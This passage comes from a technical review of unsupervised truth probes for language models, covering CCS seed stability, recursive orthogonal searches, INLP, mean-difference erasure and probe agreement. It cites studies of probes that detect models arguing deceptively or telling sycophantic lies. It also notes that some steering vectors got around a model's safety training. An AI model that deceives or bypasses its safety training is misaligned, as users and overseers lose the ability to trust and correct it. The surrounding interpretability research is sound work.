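| snli (does one sentence follow from another?) | 49 / 86 / 90 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| copa (likely causes and effects) | 51 / 55 / 68 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
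| rte (does one text follow from another?) | 46 / 50 / 61 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

On cities and amazon, the seed made almost no difference. On snli at the answer word, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, and on ent_bank at the full stop, from 48% to 94%. The medians were 86% and 93%, so at least half of the runs found a good probe while others ended near chance. Flipped signs cannot explain the bad runs, because a good probe with its sign flipped would score around 10%, not near 50%.

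A second table in the same paper lists means and standard deviations that conflict with the first table for some datasets. It gives a mean of 79% for ent_bank at the answer word, although the lowest run in the first table scored 84%. For film reviews at the full stop, it gives a standard deviation of 7 points, which is impossible if all runs lie between 87% and 89%. The tables may describe separate sets of runs. Both show stable results on cities and amazon and unstable ones in the two extreme cases, but the exact ranges are uncertain.

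Schouten and Bloem compared only accuracies, but high accuracy limits how much the probes' answers can differ. If two probes are each right on 99% of the questions, they must agree on at least 98%. So the thirty runs on cities labeled the test questions almost identically, whatever the angles between the probes. At 94% accuracy, as on amazon, two probes must agree on at least 88%. Accuracy near 50% guarantees no such agreement, so the runs on copa at the full stop might have given completely different answers even though they all scored between 47% and 52%.

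Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run of ten, which would have hidden most of this spread. If a third of all runs failed, the chance of all ten failing would be only about 1 in 59,000, so there would nearly always be a good run to keep, provided that a low loss identifies it. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their seeds to see how robust the method is. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS varied more between seeds than CRC-TPC or a standard clustering method. With some altered prompts, some CCS seeds gave a probe for the correct answer and others gave one for a character's opinion.

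Farquhar and colleagues also came closest to measuring how much answers vary between seeds. They counted how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer to a question, averaging over ten CCS seeds. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. However, this measures agreement between two methods rather than between seeds of one method. Fry and colleagues suggested comparing the answers of different probes question by question in future work.

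| Study | Seeds | Accuracy across seeds | Direction across seeds | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Fry and colleagues | 20 | averages only | yes | no |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 50 | yes | no | CCS against CRC-TPC |
| Schouten and Bloem | 30 | yes | no | no |

Even many seeds can miss solutions that training rarely reaches. If 5% of starting points lead to a solution, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will miss it and a 21% chance that thirty will. If no starting point leads to a particular probe, more runs will not find it, however low its loss is.

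### Why seeds agree when one feature dominates

Schouten and Bloem tested the two loss terms together and separately, and found that the confidence term mattered more for accuracy. Their results also help to explain why probes trained from different seeds agree, and the limits of that agreement. With both terms, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds rounded to zero on all five datasets. It was between 6 and 14 points with the consistency term alone, and between 0 and 9 points with the confidence term alone.

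The consistency term lets seeds scatter because a probe can satisfy it without finding anything. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every text gets a score near zero and a probability near 0.5, so the two halves of a pair sum to about one. A space of thousands of dimensions contains many such directions. Here is an invented pair, scored along one of them and along a direction that represents truth:

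| | Low-variance direction | Truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scores ("Yes" text, "No" text) | 0.1, 0.05 | 3, −2 |
| Probabilities | 0.525, 0.512 | 0.953, 0.119 |
| Consistency term | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Confidence term (symmetric) | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| Total loss | 0.227 | 0.007 |

The useless direction ranks higher on consistency alone, even though it doesn't put the two halves on opposite sides. The confidence term reverses the ranking, because only large scores produce probabilities near 0 or 1.

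This would also explain why Schouten and Bloem could not replace the confidence term with other ways of blocking the always-0.5 solution. They fixed the length of the weight vector, so it could not shrink to zero, and removed all dimensions in which the training activations did not vary at all. But a direction with very little variance causes the same problem as one with none.

They then measured how much of each trained direction lay in the space spanned by the activations' first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. On film reviews, the directions of probes trained for consistency alone lay almost entirely outside that space. Adding the confidence term brought them closer to it. Probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component.

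If one contrasting feature has much more variance than the others, nearly every starting point leads to it, and the seeds agree. If several features are about equally strong, the feature the probe finds can depend on the starting point. Schouten and Bloem use the eigenvalues of a related problem to link the unstable datasets to this second situation. In both cases, a strong feature can attract the probe whether or not it represents truth, which is consistent with the GPT-Neo probes that agreed with each other but performed only about as well as random ones.

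If probes trained from different random seeds agree, that is good evidence that the dataset and model have one dominant feature, but weak evidence that they have only one truth-like feature. Every training run could miss less prominent features that satisfy the consistency conditions just as well.

### Evidence from newer models

Work on newer models has used the random baseline more often than the comparison of seeds. Canavan and colleagues tested random probes alongside CCS and CRC-TPC on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also combined 128 or 256 random probes into one predictor. They gave each new probe a weight of 1 if its labels matched those of the existing members on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise. This aligns the probes' signs, so what they have in common adds up and the rest tends to cancel.

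However, the feature these probes share may not be truth. When the researchers asked about factual correctness on a dataset of political statements, CCS, single random probes and the ensembles of random probes all tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness. Probes with different starting points, and even untrained probes, can therefore share the same wrong feature on a newer model.

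Sparse autoencoders, another unsupervised method, give some idea of what happens when researchers look for many directions instead of one. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares such dictionaries trained with different seeds. In a dictionary of 512 directions, 92% had a match in the dictionary from another seed, compared with 87% for 4,096 directions and 54% for 32,768. These directions are not candidates for truth, and the larger dictionaries also spread the same activations over more entries. Still, the pattern suggests that the most prominent directions are stable across seeds while many of the finer ones are not. A CCS run returns only one direction, so repeated runs mostly find the prominent ones. Finding the rest requires keeping later runs away from the directions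 already found.

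## Searching for further probes orthogonal to earlier ones

Recursive CCS keeps each new probe away from the directions that earlier probes have used. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI lab EleutherAI, had the idea, and Roger tested it in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a CCS probe on the activations $x$ and take its direction, the unit vector $d_1$.
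2. Subtract from each activation the part that lies along this direction: $x' = x - (x \cdot d_1)\,d_1$.
3. Train a new CCS probe on the reduced activations $x'$ and take its direction $d_2$.
4. Subtract the part along $d_2$ as well, and continue.

After step 2, every activation has a zero component along $d_1$. Any weight in the second probe along that direction therefore has no effect and can be dropped, which makes $d_2$ orthogonal to $d_1$. Each iteration removes one dimension, so the search could run 1,024 times on UnifiedQA and 4,096 times on GPT-J before no dimensions remain.

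### Twenty accurate probes

Roger ran 20 iterations on activations from the last encoder layer of the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA and from the last layer of GPT-J. As in his comparison of seeds, he used ten seeds and kept only the datasets on which a labeled probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

Roger trained the probes on all the remaining datasets together. They were only slightly less accurate than separate CCS probes for each dataset, which suggests that CCS finds something the datasets share. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% when he removed the first probe's direction and trained another probe. Average accuracy fell only slightly over all 20 iterations, and the drop was especially small on UnifiedQA. He concluded that at least 20 orthogonal directions are good candidates for the model's beliefs, though this doesn't settle whether they are 20 different features.

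Roger stopped at 20 probes, before the search was exhausted. By then he had removed about 2% of UnifiedQA's dimensions and 0.5% of GPT-J's. The probes' high accuracy is more informative than their number, because even untrained probes do well on easy datasets. The 90% filter also selects datasets on which truth is easy to read, so the result may not hold for harder questions. Roger's probes often had a high loss on held-out questions, so their accuracy supports counting them as candidates more clearly than their consistency does.

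On UnifiedQA, many orthogonal directions were thus almost as accurate as the one that ordinary CCS kept returning from different seeds.

### One direction whose removal defeats every probe

Roger then removed a different direction, the one from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones. Finding this mean-difference direction requires labels. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two averages, the step is the same as before:

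$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat\Delta)\,\hat\Delta, \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

After this single removal, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy.

The two results seem to conflict. If 20 independent directions carry information about truth, removing one should leave most of that information in place. If one direction carries all of it, a search should not find 20 accurate, mutually orthogonal probes.

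The second result has a mathematical explanation. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. One half of the proof is short:

1. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation.
2. For a convex loss, such as the usual one for training labeled probes, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score.
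3. If true and false statements have the same average activation, they also have the same average score.
4. A probe that gives this one score to every statement therefore does at least as well.

Removing a single direction makes the two averages equal only if it is the direction of the mean difference, $\Delta$. If a probe's direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $\Delta$, removing it leaves a gap of $\|\Delta\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$ between the averages. Even with a cosine of 0.4, 92% of the gap remains.

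For $k$ orthogonal directions, the remaining gap is $\|\Delta\|\sqrt{1 - c_1^2 - \dots - c_k^2}$. The sum of the squares cannot exceed 1, so 20 orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of up to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, with the mean difference. All 20 could therefore get their accuracy from the same gap. A probe with a small cosine can still be accurate if the activations vary little along its direction for other reasons.

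Here is an invented example with two dimensions. The model represents truth along the first axis, and the activations do not vary at all along the second. The first probe may keep some weight on the second axis from its random start and end up with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| After removing the probe's direction | $(0.36, -0.48)$ | $(-0.36, 0.48)$ |
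| After removing the mean difference | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

A second probe with the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ still separates the statements perfectly. The search has found two orthogonal perfect probes, although the model represents truth along one axis. Both probes use the same number, whereas Roger described orthogonal probes as using completely different information.

Burns had proposed searching instead for a second feature *uncorrelated* with the first. In the example, the two probes' scores are perfectly correlated. A reader of Roger's post worked out which direction to remove to prevent this. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the scores of probes with weights $v$ and $w$ have covariance $w^\top \Sigma v$. This is zero when $w$ is orthogonal to $\Sigma v$, so the search should remove $\Sigma v$ rather than $v$. In the example, $\Sigma v$ lies along the first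 axis, and removing it leaves nothing for a second probe to find. Roger's version of recursive CCS does not remove $\Sigma v$.

The theorem applies to convex losses, not to accuracy. For example, suppose four true statements score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four false ones score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, but the sign of the score classifies 75% of the statements correctly. Roger acknowledged that such datasets exist, so the fall to 50% accuracy doesn't follow from the theorem alone and partly reflects how real activations are distributed.

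Burns wondered whether CCS could find the mean-difference direction without labels. He suggested sorting the statements into two groups by CCS's predictions and taking the difference between the groups' averages. How well this works depends on how accurate those predictions are, since any errors would shift both averages.

### The same search with labels

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced an earlier version of the loop, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. Each round of INLP trains a classifier on labeled data, whereas recursive CCS trains an unsupervised probe. They prove that any two classifiers INLP finds are orthogonal. They designed it to erase information from representations, such as gender from word vectors.

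One test of INLP used the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier told the two genders apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds, when a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. The researchers concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span gender in the word vectors.

However, they had labeled the gendered words by their position along a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and erasing this property still took many rounds. The number of rounds therefore reflects how much information each removal leaves behind and is not a count of separate features.

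The mean difference also needs far fewer projections here. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection along it removed gender as effectively as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They explain that INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, is fitted to give the widest gap between the two groups, so its direction depends only on the points near the boundary, while the mean difference depends on every point. Both of Roger's results thus have a counterpart in word vectors, so they probably come from the way linear classifiers work and not from anything special about truth.

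The same contrast appears in newer models. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. Erasing a single direction, chosen to damage a classifier as much as possible, lowered the AUROC to about 0.50, whereas 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

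Probes for deception have found even more directions. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. INLP found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter version and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Larger models have more dimensions, which may explain the increase as much as a richer representation of deception does.

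Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, applied INLP to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with less conclusive results. At the deeper of two layers, an ordinary labeled probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and INLP had 0.82 on a game where the model has to convince a user of something false about itself. On the other three datasets, the ordinary probe was close to or below chance at that layer, so there was little signal for INLP to remove.

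The number of accurate orthogonal probes also seems to be limited. *Truth Forest* (2023) describes truthfulness probes trained on labeled data with a penalty for not being orthogonal to each other. As the penalty grew stronger, fewer probes were effective, although those that remained performed about equally well.

Few of these searches included a test of whether a later probe's answers to new questions would differ from an earlier one's. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using labeled statements from domains such as definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction. They first ran INLP on all domains together. The first five orthogonal directions were accurate in every domain, much like Roger's 20.

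They then removed four of these general directions and ran INLP on each domain separately. The new probes were still accurate in their own domain but dropped toward chance in the others. A probe that is accurate on fiction but near chance on logic cannot be a copy of one that is accurate on both. This is better evidence for several distinct features than any number of orthogonal probes with the same accuracy. But this test requires knowing both the domains and the labels, and an unsupervised search has neither.

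### Cones of directions that change the answer

All the searches so far look for directions from which a probe can *read* truth. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions that *change* what the model answers. They gave models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and asked for "Yes" if the statement was true and "No" if it was false. They then trained sets of one to five orthonormal vectors, meaning orthogonal vectors of length 1, with a loss that rewards three things:

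- Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing the vector's direction from the activations for a true statement makes it answer "No".
- The model's responses to unrelated instructions stay nearly the same.

A cone is the set of all combinations of these vectors with weights that are not negative. To test one, they drew random directions from it and measured how often removing a direction turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one. These are the percentages:

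| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models have working cones of five dimensions, the most that Yu and colleagues tried. Gemma-2-2B supports two dimensions, and Qwen2.5-3B clearly supports only one. Qwen2.5-3B did better with four dimensions than with two, which suggests that some of these results were limited by how the cones were trained and not just by the model. Using a different causal method, Cho and colleagues similarly localized the effect to at most five dimensions.

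The supervision comes from true and false statements with "Yes" and "No" as target answers. Yu and colleagues describe the training signal as the models' own answers, but the models were right almost every time, so this is nearly the same as using labels.

It is less clear that the cones represent truth. A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would meet the first two conditions, because the method always adds vectors to produce "Yes" and removes them to produce "No". CCS avoids this problem by subtracting separate averages for the two answers, but the cone method has no such step.

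Yu and colleagues also compared the vectors with the mean-difference direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector's cosine similarity with it was between 0.12 and 0.23, and the others' were around $10^{-9}$. They take this as a sign that the mean difference captures only one facet of truth. But random directions in this space would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. Values millions of times smaller suggest that the procedure forced the other vectors to be orthogonal to the mean difference, in which case their near-zero similarities are not evidence about the model.

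### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

The longest list comes from an informal experiment that a researcher described on an online forum in July 2024. The experiment used steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its activations. An unsupervised method had found a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, respond to ordinary questions with computer code. The researcher then trained new vectors to produce the same activations eight layers later, requiring each to be orthogonal to all earlier ones.

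This search used no labels, but it looked for vectors that reproduced the effect of the first one. It produced 1,558 vectors before they began shrinking to zero, and roughly the first 800 made the model write code. Most of the later ones led to refusals or got around the model's safety training.

The original vector had a length of 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20 and stopped working when scaled down to 7. This fits an explanation Roger offered in the discussion, that a single direction produces the effect and each vector has a small component along it. If that component is the same for all 800 orthogonal vectors, it can be at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 3.5%, of their length. A vector of length 20 would then push the model by at most 0.7 along the effective direction. The original would push it that far if its cosine with that direction were only 0.1.

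The average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, which seemed to count against this explanation. But averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of 20 has a length of only about 4.5. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, they produced code.

The researcher also tried vectors that made the model act like an alien species or pose science problems, and again estimated that there were about 800 orthogonal vectors that produced each behavior. Such similar estimates for unrelated behaviors suggest that the count depends more on the model and the search than on the concept.

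### Labels used and models tested

The searches differ widely in how much outside information they use:

| Search | Property | Supervision | Orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive CCS (Roger) | truth | contrast pairs; labels to choose datasets and signs | 20, where the search stopped |
| INLP (Ravfogel and colleagues) | gender of words | labels from one direction | dozens to hundreds |
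| INLP (Boxo and colleagues) | deception | labels from the model's instructions | 20 to nearly 100 |
| INLP in two stages (Ying and colleagues) | truth | labels and domains | 5 general ones, plus others for single domains |
| Cones (Yu and colleagues) | "Yes" or "No" to a statement | true and false statements with target answers | up to 5, the most tried |
| Steering vectors | writing code | imitation of a first vector | about 800 |

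Only recursive CCS searches for truth without training on labels, and the evidence for it comes from two models that are long out of date. Burns wrote in 2023 that he would love to see more experiments of this kind, but nobody appears to have published a recursive CCS run on a model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest test on a recent model repeats CCS without requiring the probes to be orthogonal. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 CCS runs on the middle layer of Gemma 3, 70 of which correctly classified at least 90% of held-out general factual questions. Schouten and Bloem's version of CCS computes its solutions directly, so it needs no repeated searches, but they tested it on the older Llama-2-7b.

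Roger observed that supervised probes leave about as much information behind as CCS does, and INLP, which uses labels, still finds accurate probes round after round in models as recent as Llama-3.3-70B. A new run of recursive CCS on such a model would therefore probably find many accurate probes too, at least on datasets where the first one is accurate.

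## When two probes count as the same feature

Roger's recursive search found 20 accurate probes on UnifiedQA, each at right angles to all the others. These probes may detect 20 different features or the same feature in 20 ways. Roger and Burns disagreed about this in the discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, and their disagreement depends on what "the same feature" should mean.

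### Twenty bits or none

Burns had expected to need only 1 to 3 bits to pick from a short list of features, and Roger took the result as evidence against that short list. Telling 20 probes apart takes only $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, but Roger had also found that a weighted sum of two probes often has low loss and high accuracy after its scale and constant are adjusted. If each of the 20 directions can be in or out of the sum, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and picking one takes 20 bits.

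Burns replied that he had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He liked the experiment, but he did not think it showed many functionally different features. If all 20 directions sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups, they are equivalent for his purposes. His best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters. In hundreds of dimensions, many differently tilted surfaces can separate two such clusters and give the same answers.

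The figure of 20 bits doesn't determine whether two probes count as the same feature, because it assumes that each weight is either 0 or 1. Combining the same 20 directions with ten possible values per weight would take 66 bits, and the number grows without limit as the weights get finer. These bits specify a direction, but someone who wants the model's answers has to choose among sets of answers, and a million directions may give the same set.

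### One feature that looks like twenty

Alex Mennen, a reader of the post, described data in which every coordinate of an activation equals the same number plus a little independent noise. Here is a version with figures. Each question gives 20 coordinates, which could be differences between the halves of its contrast pair:

$$x_i = X + \varepsilon_i$$

$X$ is 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and each noise term $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The activations encode the same fact about each question 20 times.

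A probe that reads a single coordinate goes wrong when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. This happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe is 97.7% accurate. The coordinates are orthogonal, and removing one of them leaves the other 19 untouched, so a recursive search can return all 20. The mean-difference direction points equally along every coordinate, and removing it subtracts the average from each:

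$$x_i - \bar{x} = \varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon}$$

$X$ has dropped out, and no probe can beat chance. One feature therefore reproduces the pattern of Roger's results:

| Roger's experiments | The example |
|---|---|
| 20 orthogonal probes with similar accuracy | 20 coordinates, 97.7% each |
| Removing the first direction lowers accuracy from 92% to 91% | The other 19 coordinates are unaffected |
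| Removing the mean difference lowers accuracy to about 50% | 50% |
| Sums of probes are often good probes | The sum of any two coordinates is 99.8% accurate |

A sum of ten coordinates makes about one error in eight billion questions. Nearly all of the million combinations behind the 20-bit figure therefore give practically the same answers, so picking one at random would rarely reduce accuracy.

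The example is also consistent with the similarity between seeds. Suppose the probes from different seeds each have a cosine of 0.63 with the mean difference and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then $0.63^2$, or about 0.4. Given one of these probes, 19 more probes, orthogonal to it and to each other, can split the rest of the mean difference equally, and each of the 19 will be 94% accurate.

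A search finds accurate probes in several rounds only if its probes stop short of the best direction. The average of the 20 coordinates makes almost no errors, so a search that found it first would leave nothing for a second round to find. Mennen explains that a probe may stop short because its training doesn't reward a better direction. If true statements sit at $(1, 1)$ and false ones at $(-1, -1)$, a probe that copies the first coordinate does as well as one that averages the two. With noise, the average has a lower loss, and a stronger penalty on large weights would also push probes toward it. The number of accurate rounds therefore depends on how the probes were trained as well as on the model.

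### Why one removal can erase a feature with many copies

Roger had concluded from the mean-difference result that the many good directions were not due to redundancy in the data. Mennen objected that the data in his example are highly redundant, yet removing one direction erases all the linearly readable information about the feature. Roger replied by distinguishing "correlation redundancy", where many directions each track the feature, from "ablation redundancy", where the feature stays readable after any one direction is removed. He agreed that real datasets have correlation redundancy. He had wanted to rule out ablation redundancy, because it would mean that no single direction holds all the linearly readable information.

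Mennen thought that ablation redundancy really measured nonlinearity. He pointed out that removing the direction $\Sigma v$ from the activations, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, makes the scores of later probes uncorrelated with those of the probe $v$. If $v$ measures the feature exactly, later scores are also uncorrelated with the feature, however many copies of it the activations contain. If the activations are normally distributed, later scores are independent of $v$'s scores, and so of any yes/no feature determined by whether $v \cdot x$ passes a threshold.

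Only a nonlinear feature can survive no matter which single direction is removed. Mennen's example was $x^2 + y^2$, with $x$ and $y$ independent and normal. Reading $x$ helps to predict this sum, and once $x$ is removed, reading $y$ helps just as much. But $y$ is not a copy of $x$, because each contributes its own part of the sum. Roger accepted that removing one direction is always enough for linear features. He held that truth is not exactly linear in the activations, and that this is why CCS and labeled probes miss the direction that holds all the information about truth.

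An accurate linear probe and roughly normal data are enough to make a single removal of the mean difference work. Its success therefore does not establish that there is functionally one truth-like feature, which is how Burns had interpreted it. Another reader constructed data with two separate dimensions that both predict truth, and removing the mean difference defeated linear classifiers there too.

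For example, suppose a model has two features, $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 or −1. Each matches the truth on 90% of questions, and their errors are independent, so they differ on 18% of questions. The mean difference between questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No" lies along $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction leaves only $A - B$, which is 0 on 82% of questions, 2 on 9% and −2 on 9%, whichever answer is correct. It therefore carries no information about the truth, even though $A$ and $B$ each did.

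Removing $\Sigma v$ does separate the two cases. In the example with 20 copies, if the first probe reads the first coordinate, $\Sigma v$ is proportional to $(1.25, 1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. With two features, if the first probe reads $A$, $\Sigma v$ is proportional to $(1, 0.64)$. Removing it leaves $B - 0.64A$, which always has the same sign as $B$, so the second probe recovers $B$ completely.

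| Direction removed | Best accuracy left, one feature in 20 copies | Best accuracy left, two features |
|---|---|---|
| The first probe's own direction $v$ | nearly 100% | 90% |
| The mean difference | 50% | 50% |
| $\Sigma v$ | 68% | 90% |

Roger removed the first probe's direction in one experiment and the mean difference in the other. Neither experiment can distinguish between these two cases.

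### Angles mislead when activations form clusters

If activations spread equally in all directions, two probes at an angle $\theta$ disagree on the fraction $\theta/\pi$ of points that lie between their dividing surfaces. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to 66 degrees, so the probes agree on 63% of questions, not much more than the 50% expected of two unrelated probes.

Activations that form two clusters behave very differently. In the example with 20 copies, any two coordinates are orthogonal, and they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

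$$0.977^2 + 0.023^2 \approx 0.956$$

On evenly spread data, two probes would need a cosine of 0.99 to agree on 95.6% of questions. The probes with a cosine of 0.4 that share a large part of the mean difference would disagree on fewer than one question in fifty million. Two probes separated by the same angle can therefore disagree often or almost never.

Accurate probes with unstable directions also occur in practice. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes labeled probes trained with five seeds on hierarchical reasoning models, which are networks built to solve puzzles. On mazes, several probes reached 78% to 85% accuracy, but their directions were not reproducible across seeds.

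Ying and colleagues correct the angle for the shape of the data. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The corrected cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Researchers trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared how well the corrected and ordinary cosines predicted the resulting AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. The corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation and the ordinary one for 56%. They explain that the activations they used effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so the thousands of others add noise to the ordinary cosine but hardly affect either probe's answers.

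Two coordinates in the example have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a corrected cosine of 0.8. The corrected cosine is a large improvement, but it measures correlation rather than agreement. Two probes with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8 would agree on about 80% of questions, whereas these coordinates agree on 95.6%. Burns asked whether the probes sort statements into the same groups, and comparing their answers tests this directly.

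### How far two accurate probes can disagree

Roger published his probes' accuracies but not their individual answers. The accuracies still limit how often two probes can disagree, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The first two probes on UnifiedQA, with accuracies of 92% and 91%, can disagree on at most $8\% + 9\% = 17\%$ of questions. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 15.6%. If the less accurate probe also got wrong every question the other got wrong, they would disagree on 1%.

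High accuracy does not establish that two probes are the same, because there are about 1.9 trillion ways to answer exactly 91 out of 100 questions correctly. But each of these labelings differs from the truth on only nine of the questions tested.

A search judged by accuracy can hardly reveal a rival to truth. Suppose a feature represents popular opinion, which is right on 70% of the test questions. A probe that read this feature perfectly would score 70% and look like a poor truth probe. If popular opinion were right on 99% of the questions, the probe would look excellent, but a test set of 400 questions would contain only about four on which popular opinion differs from truth. Roger's 20 probes stayed accurate on average, so they include few rivals that would be easy to notice on these datasets. They might still include several that differ from truth on kinds of questions the datasets don't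 include.

A reader of the post suggested combining the 20 probes into one. Roger doubted that this would help much, since a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, which training could have found directly. Another reader expected an improvement on new questions, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. Roger had not tried it and invited others to. In the example with 20 copies, averaging removes practically all errors. If averaging Roger's probes instead left accuracy at 92%, that would suggest the probes mostly get the same questions wrong, as Burns's account predicts.

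### When two methods make the same mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues compared answers directly, though between CCS and CRC-TPC and not between the probes of one search. Since two accurate methods agree often whatever they read, they set the share of matching answers against the level expected of independent methods. If the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, that level is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If two methods are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they would agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions. If they instead agree on 90%, they disagree on 10%. Since their error rates add up to 60%, they must both be wrong on the same 25% of questions, which accounts for most of each method's mistakes. This would be good evidence that both follow the same feature and that this feature is something other than truth.

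In every case, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than independent methods would. Since CRC-TPC has no consistency term, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. Angles alone would have made the two methods look less similar, as Fry and colleagues had found an average cosine of only 0.17 between their directions.

However, agreement above what independence would predict is only weak evidence that two probes found the same feature. Two different features will also agree that much if both are unreliable on the same difficult questions. The figures are averages over ten CCS seeds, which could hide a split between two features. If half of the seeds matched CRC-TPC on every question and the other half on only 50%, the average would be 75%.

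### Agreement on familiar questions may not last

Burns wants to use probes on questions that people cannot answer. Two probes that agree on film reviews and common facts are equivalent for that purpose only if they also agree on those questions. Several results on newer models give reason to doubt that they would.

Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction that combined both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have shown how differently the two directions handle negation.

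The test material also affects how the probes compare. On common facts, the single direction was about five points behind a labeled probe. On more obscure facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and the labeled probe 0.854. When Vicidomini mixed these facts with questions about popular misconceptions, the AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.841. He attributes the small change on obscure facts to gaps in the model's knowledge, and the large change on the mixture to one direction having to work for different kinds of material. Probes that look interchangeable on common facts may therefore differ on a more varied set of questions.

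Ying and colleagues found a sharper drop in performance on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer, and collected the cases in which the model changed its answer to match. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs above 0.95 within their own domain, but only about 0.55 on these sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on both, so it would have nearly matched the other probes on ordinary statements while differing considerably from them on the lies.

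The best questions for comparing probes are designed to make likely rivals give different answers. For example, Canavan and colleagues used political statements, which can distinguish a probe that follows the statements' political leaning from one that follows their correctness. They warn that a method's failure could otherwise go unnoticed until someone used it on questions without known answers.

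### Probes with the same answers can differ under intervention

Some researchers want to change a model's behavior as well as read its activations. For them, two directions count as separate only if changing one leaves the other alone. Orthogonality ensures this at the layer where the change takes place. If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ does not affect the part along $r$:

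$$r^\top(x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

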